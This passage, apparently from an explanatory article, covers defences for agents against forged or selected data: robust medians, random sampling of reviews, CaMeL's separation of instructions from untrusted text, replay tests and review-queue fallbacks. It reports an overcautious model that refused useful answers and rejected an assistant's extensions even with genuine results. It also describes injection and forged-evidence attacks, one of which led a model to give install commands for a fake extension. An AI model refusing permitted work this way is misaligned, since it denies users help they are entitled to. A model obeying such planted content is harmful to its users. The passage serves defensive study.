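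Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The median shifts by 0.14σ if 10% of the sensors are corrupted and by 0.97σ if 40% are. Forged readings of 1,000σ would have moved it no further, so the attacker loses nothing by choosing less conspicuous values.

A single shift of 0.32σ matters little, but repeated shifts can accumulate. If a navigation system adds up 100 such medians to track its position, the random errors largely cancel and leave about 1.4σ, while the attacker's shifts add up to 32σ. *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) argues, without giving measurements, that teams of drones are especially vulnerable when they replan or hand over tasks, because each drone's small error can look plausible while the team's plans become incompatible.

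Averaging over time can also expose the attacker. In 2021 Sai Praneeth Karimireddy, Lie He and Martin Jaggi proved that attackers can defeat rules that treat each round separately, and proposed averaging each computer's contributions over several rounds before combining them. In the sensor example, an honest sensor's average error over 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.1σ. A sensor that always reads 1.5σ too high is then 15 standard deviations out, so the attacker has to make the shifts about ten times smaller to stay hidden. This works only if the agent can recognise each source from one round to the next, and an attacker who can keep creating new names can prevent that. The agent may also exclude an honest thermometer that stands near a heater.

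If the defender sets a fixed limit on acceptable readings, an attacker can shift readings right up to that limit. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) treats this as a game in which the attacker chooses the size of the shift and the defender chooses the limit. In the simulated games, both sides do best by choosing at random among several values. With 20 sensors and both sides playing this way, the attacker's payoff rose from 0.018 with two corrupted sensors to 0.11 with four.

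### True reports chosen by the attacker

Robust rules have nothing to reject when every report is true and the attacker has only chosen which ones the agent sees. The half-truth attacks described earlier work this way. The survey by Wei and colleagues also cites attacks that misled fake-news detectors just by inserting genuine user comments.

The remedy is for the agent to draw its own random sample. Suppose 40 of a package's 200 reviews report serious trouble, and an attacker shows the agent ten of the other 160. If the agent instead draws ten reviews at random from the full list, the chance that it sees no complaint is about one in ten. With 30 reviews, the chance is less than one in 1,000. This works only if the agent can access the complete list and the list is hard to edit. Public logs that allow additions but no deletions can make editing hard, although an attacker can still add reviews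 under many names.

### Separating data from instructions

An injected instruction can work from a single document if the model obeys it, even when most sources are sound. The most thorough defence keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, one model writes a short program from the user's request before the system reads anything else. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts details such as dates or addresses from untrusted documents. The harness runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks actions that would break its security rules, such as sending a private file to an address found in a stranger's email.

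On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The drop in completion is modest here, but it is larger when the agent can't plan until it has read the documents, as when a user asks it to follow the steps in a manual.

Separation doesn't make the extracted details true. If the user asks for the package that most reviewers recommend, forged reviews still determine which package the agent chooses. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, models were much better at ignoring hidden instructions than at doubting false evidence. Instructions hidden in a web page succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average, while pages offering false evidence from apparently separate sources succeeded in 25%. The hidden instructions were not adapted to each model, so a determined attacker could succeed with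 them more often.

### Checks that a recording can't pass

In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to detect replayed recordings such as Stuxnet's. The controller adds a small random signal to a plant's controls and checks whether the sensor readings respond to it.

Suppose a temperature normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the controller randomly raises or lowers it by half a degree before each reading. If each change affects only the next reading, about 49 readings are enough to detect a replay with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing it. The changes increase the variance of the temperature by 25%. Changes of a quarter of a degree would increase it by only about 6%, but the test would then need about 179 readings. Either test may take too long for a plant that could be damaged within a minute.

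The test fails if the attacker can see the signal and calculate the right response, as in the illusory attacks on reinforcement-learning agents. Mirrors defeat similar tests on lidars.

Software agents face replays too. An attacker can keep sending an old, correctly signed list of packages so the agent never learns of a security update. The Update Framework, a standard for distributing software, counters this with signed timestamps that expire. An agent can also send a random number with each request and require the signed reply to include it, which proves the reply is fresh and comes from the key holder. The agent can check that a scanner works at all by occasionally giving it a harmless file that every scanner should flag.

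### Acting only when every possibility is safe

Sometimes an agent can act well without finding out which observations are false. It lists every state of the world that fits the data, allowing for a set number of corrupted sources, and takes only actions that are safe in every one of those states. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* tests this on a simulated vehicle with eight sensors, two for each component of its position and velocity. The attacker falsified three sensors with readings that obeyed the vehicle's laws of motion. Four states fitted the data, and the controller could not tell which was real. It kept the vehicle within its limits by choosing accelerations that were safe in all four, and these were usually close to the ones already planned.

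If the attacker controls no more sensors than the agent allows for, the true state is always on the list, so the rule never approves an unsafe action. But there may be no safe action left to approve, and the paper's guarantee applies only while one exists. The search also grows quickly, from 56 possible sets of honest sensors when three out of eight are false to about 30 million when ten out of 30 are.

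An attacker can exploit this caution to block the agent. In the earlier power-grid example, two lines carried 60 and 40 megawatts into a town, and a third meter measured the total. Suppose the first line can safely carry 100 megawatts, so the operator could add 40. If the attacker changes that line's reading to 100, the operator knows that one meter is wrong but not which. The line could be carrying 60 or 100 megawatts, and any increase might overload it, so the operator can't safely use the 40 megawatts of spare capacity.

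An agent that reads documents is in a worse position, because almost any document could be false. If the package-installing agent must allow for every favourable report being forged, it will never install anything. It can look for a less risky action that is acceptable whether or not the reports are forged, such as running the package in an isolated environment, although some malicious programs do no harm until they run outside it.

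Chen and colleagues found this kind of excessive caution in Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked two models to recommend extensions for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, in ten situations where a bad extension could do serious harm. When forged search results promoted a fake extension, Claude rejected it all ten times, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted it every time and gave the command to install it. With genuine search results, GPT-5.4 mini always gave a useful answer. Claude never did, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw itself or the use of its extensions. When the researchers changed four tasks so that the extension only had to read information, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer in three of them.

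### Fallbacks and human help

Every agent needs a fallback for when it can't decide. For a package installer, the obvious fallback is to keep the version it already has. That is safe if the new version might be malicious, but dangerous if the new version repairs a flaw that attackers are using, because an attacker can then keep the flaw open with a single forged objection to the update. The agent could instead disable the vulnerable feature until it decides. Whatever fallback the designers choose, they should assume that an attacker will try to trigger it.

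Handing the matter to a person is often the best fallback, but people have limited time. Suppose a reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour and the agents normally send eight. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from request to decision:

1 / (12 − 8) hours = 15 minutes

If an attacker triggers three extra cases an hour, the average rises to an hour. With four, the queue grows without limit. Four is only half the number of cases the agents generate, but it is enough because the reviewer was already busy two-thirds of the time.

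A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had a similar effect without an attacker. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many cars did this at once that the requests piled up, and some cars stood in the road waiting. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions with less delay.

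Operators can put irreversible decisions first in the queue and group cases that depend on the same document, so that one answer settles them all. They can also limit how many cases any one source may trigger, although an attacker with many names can get around that. The system also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. If silence counts as approval, a flood of requests leads to false reassurance, as happens when software treats a scanner's refusal as a pass. If silence counts as denial, the flood can block the agent.
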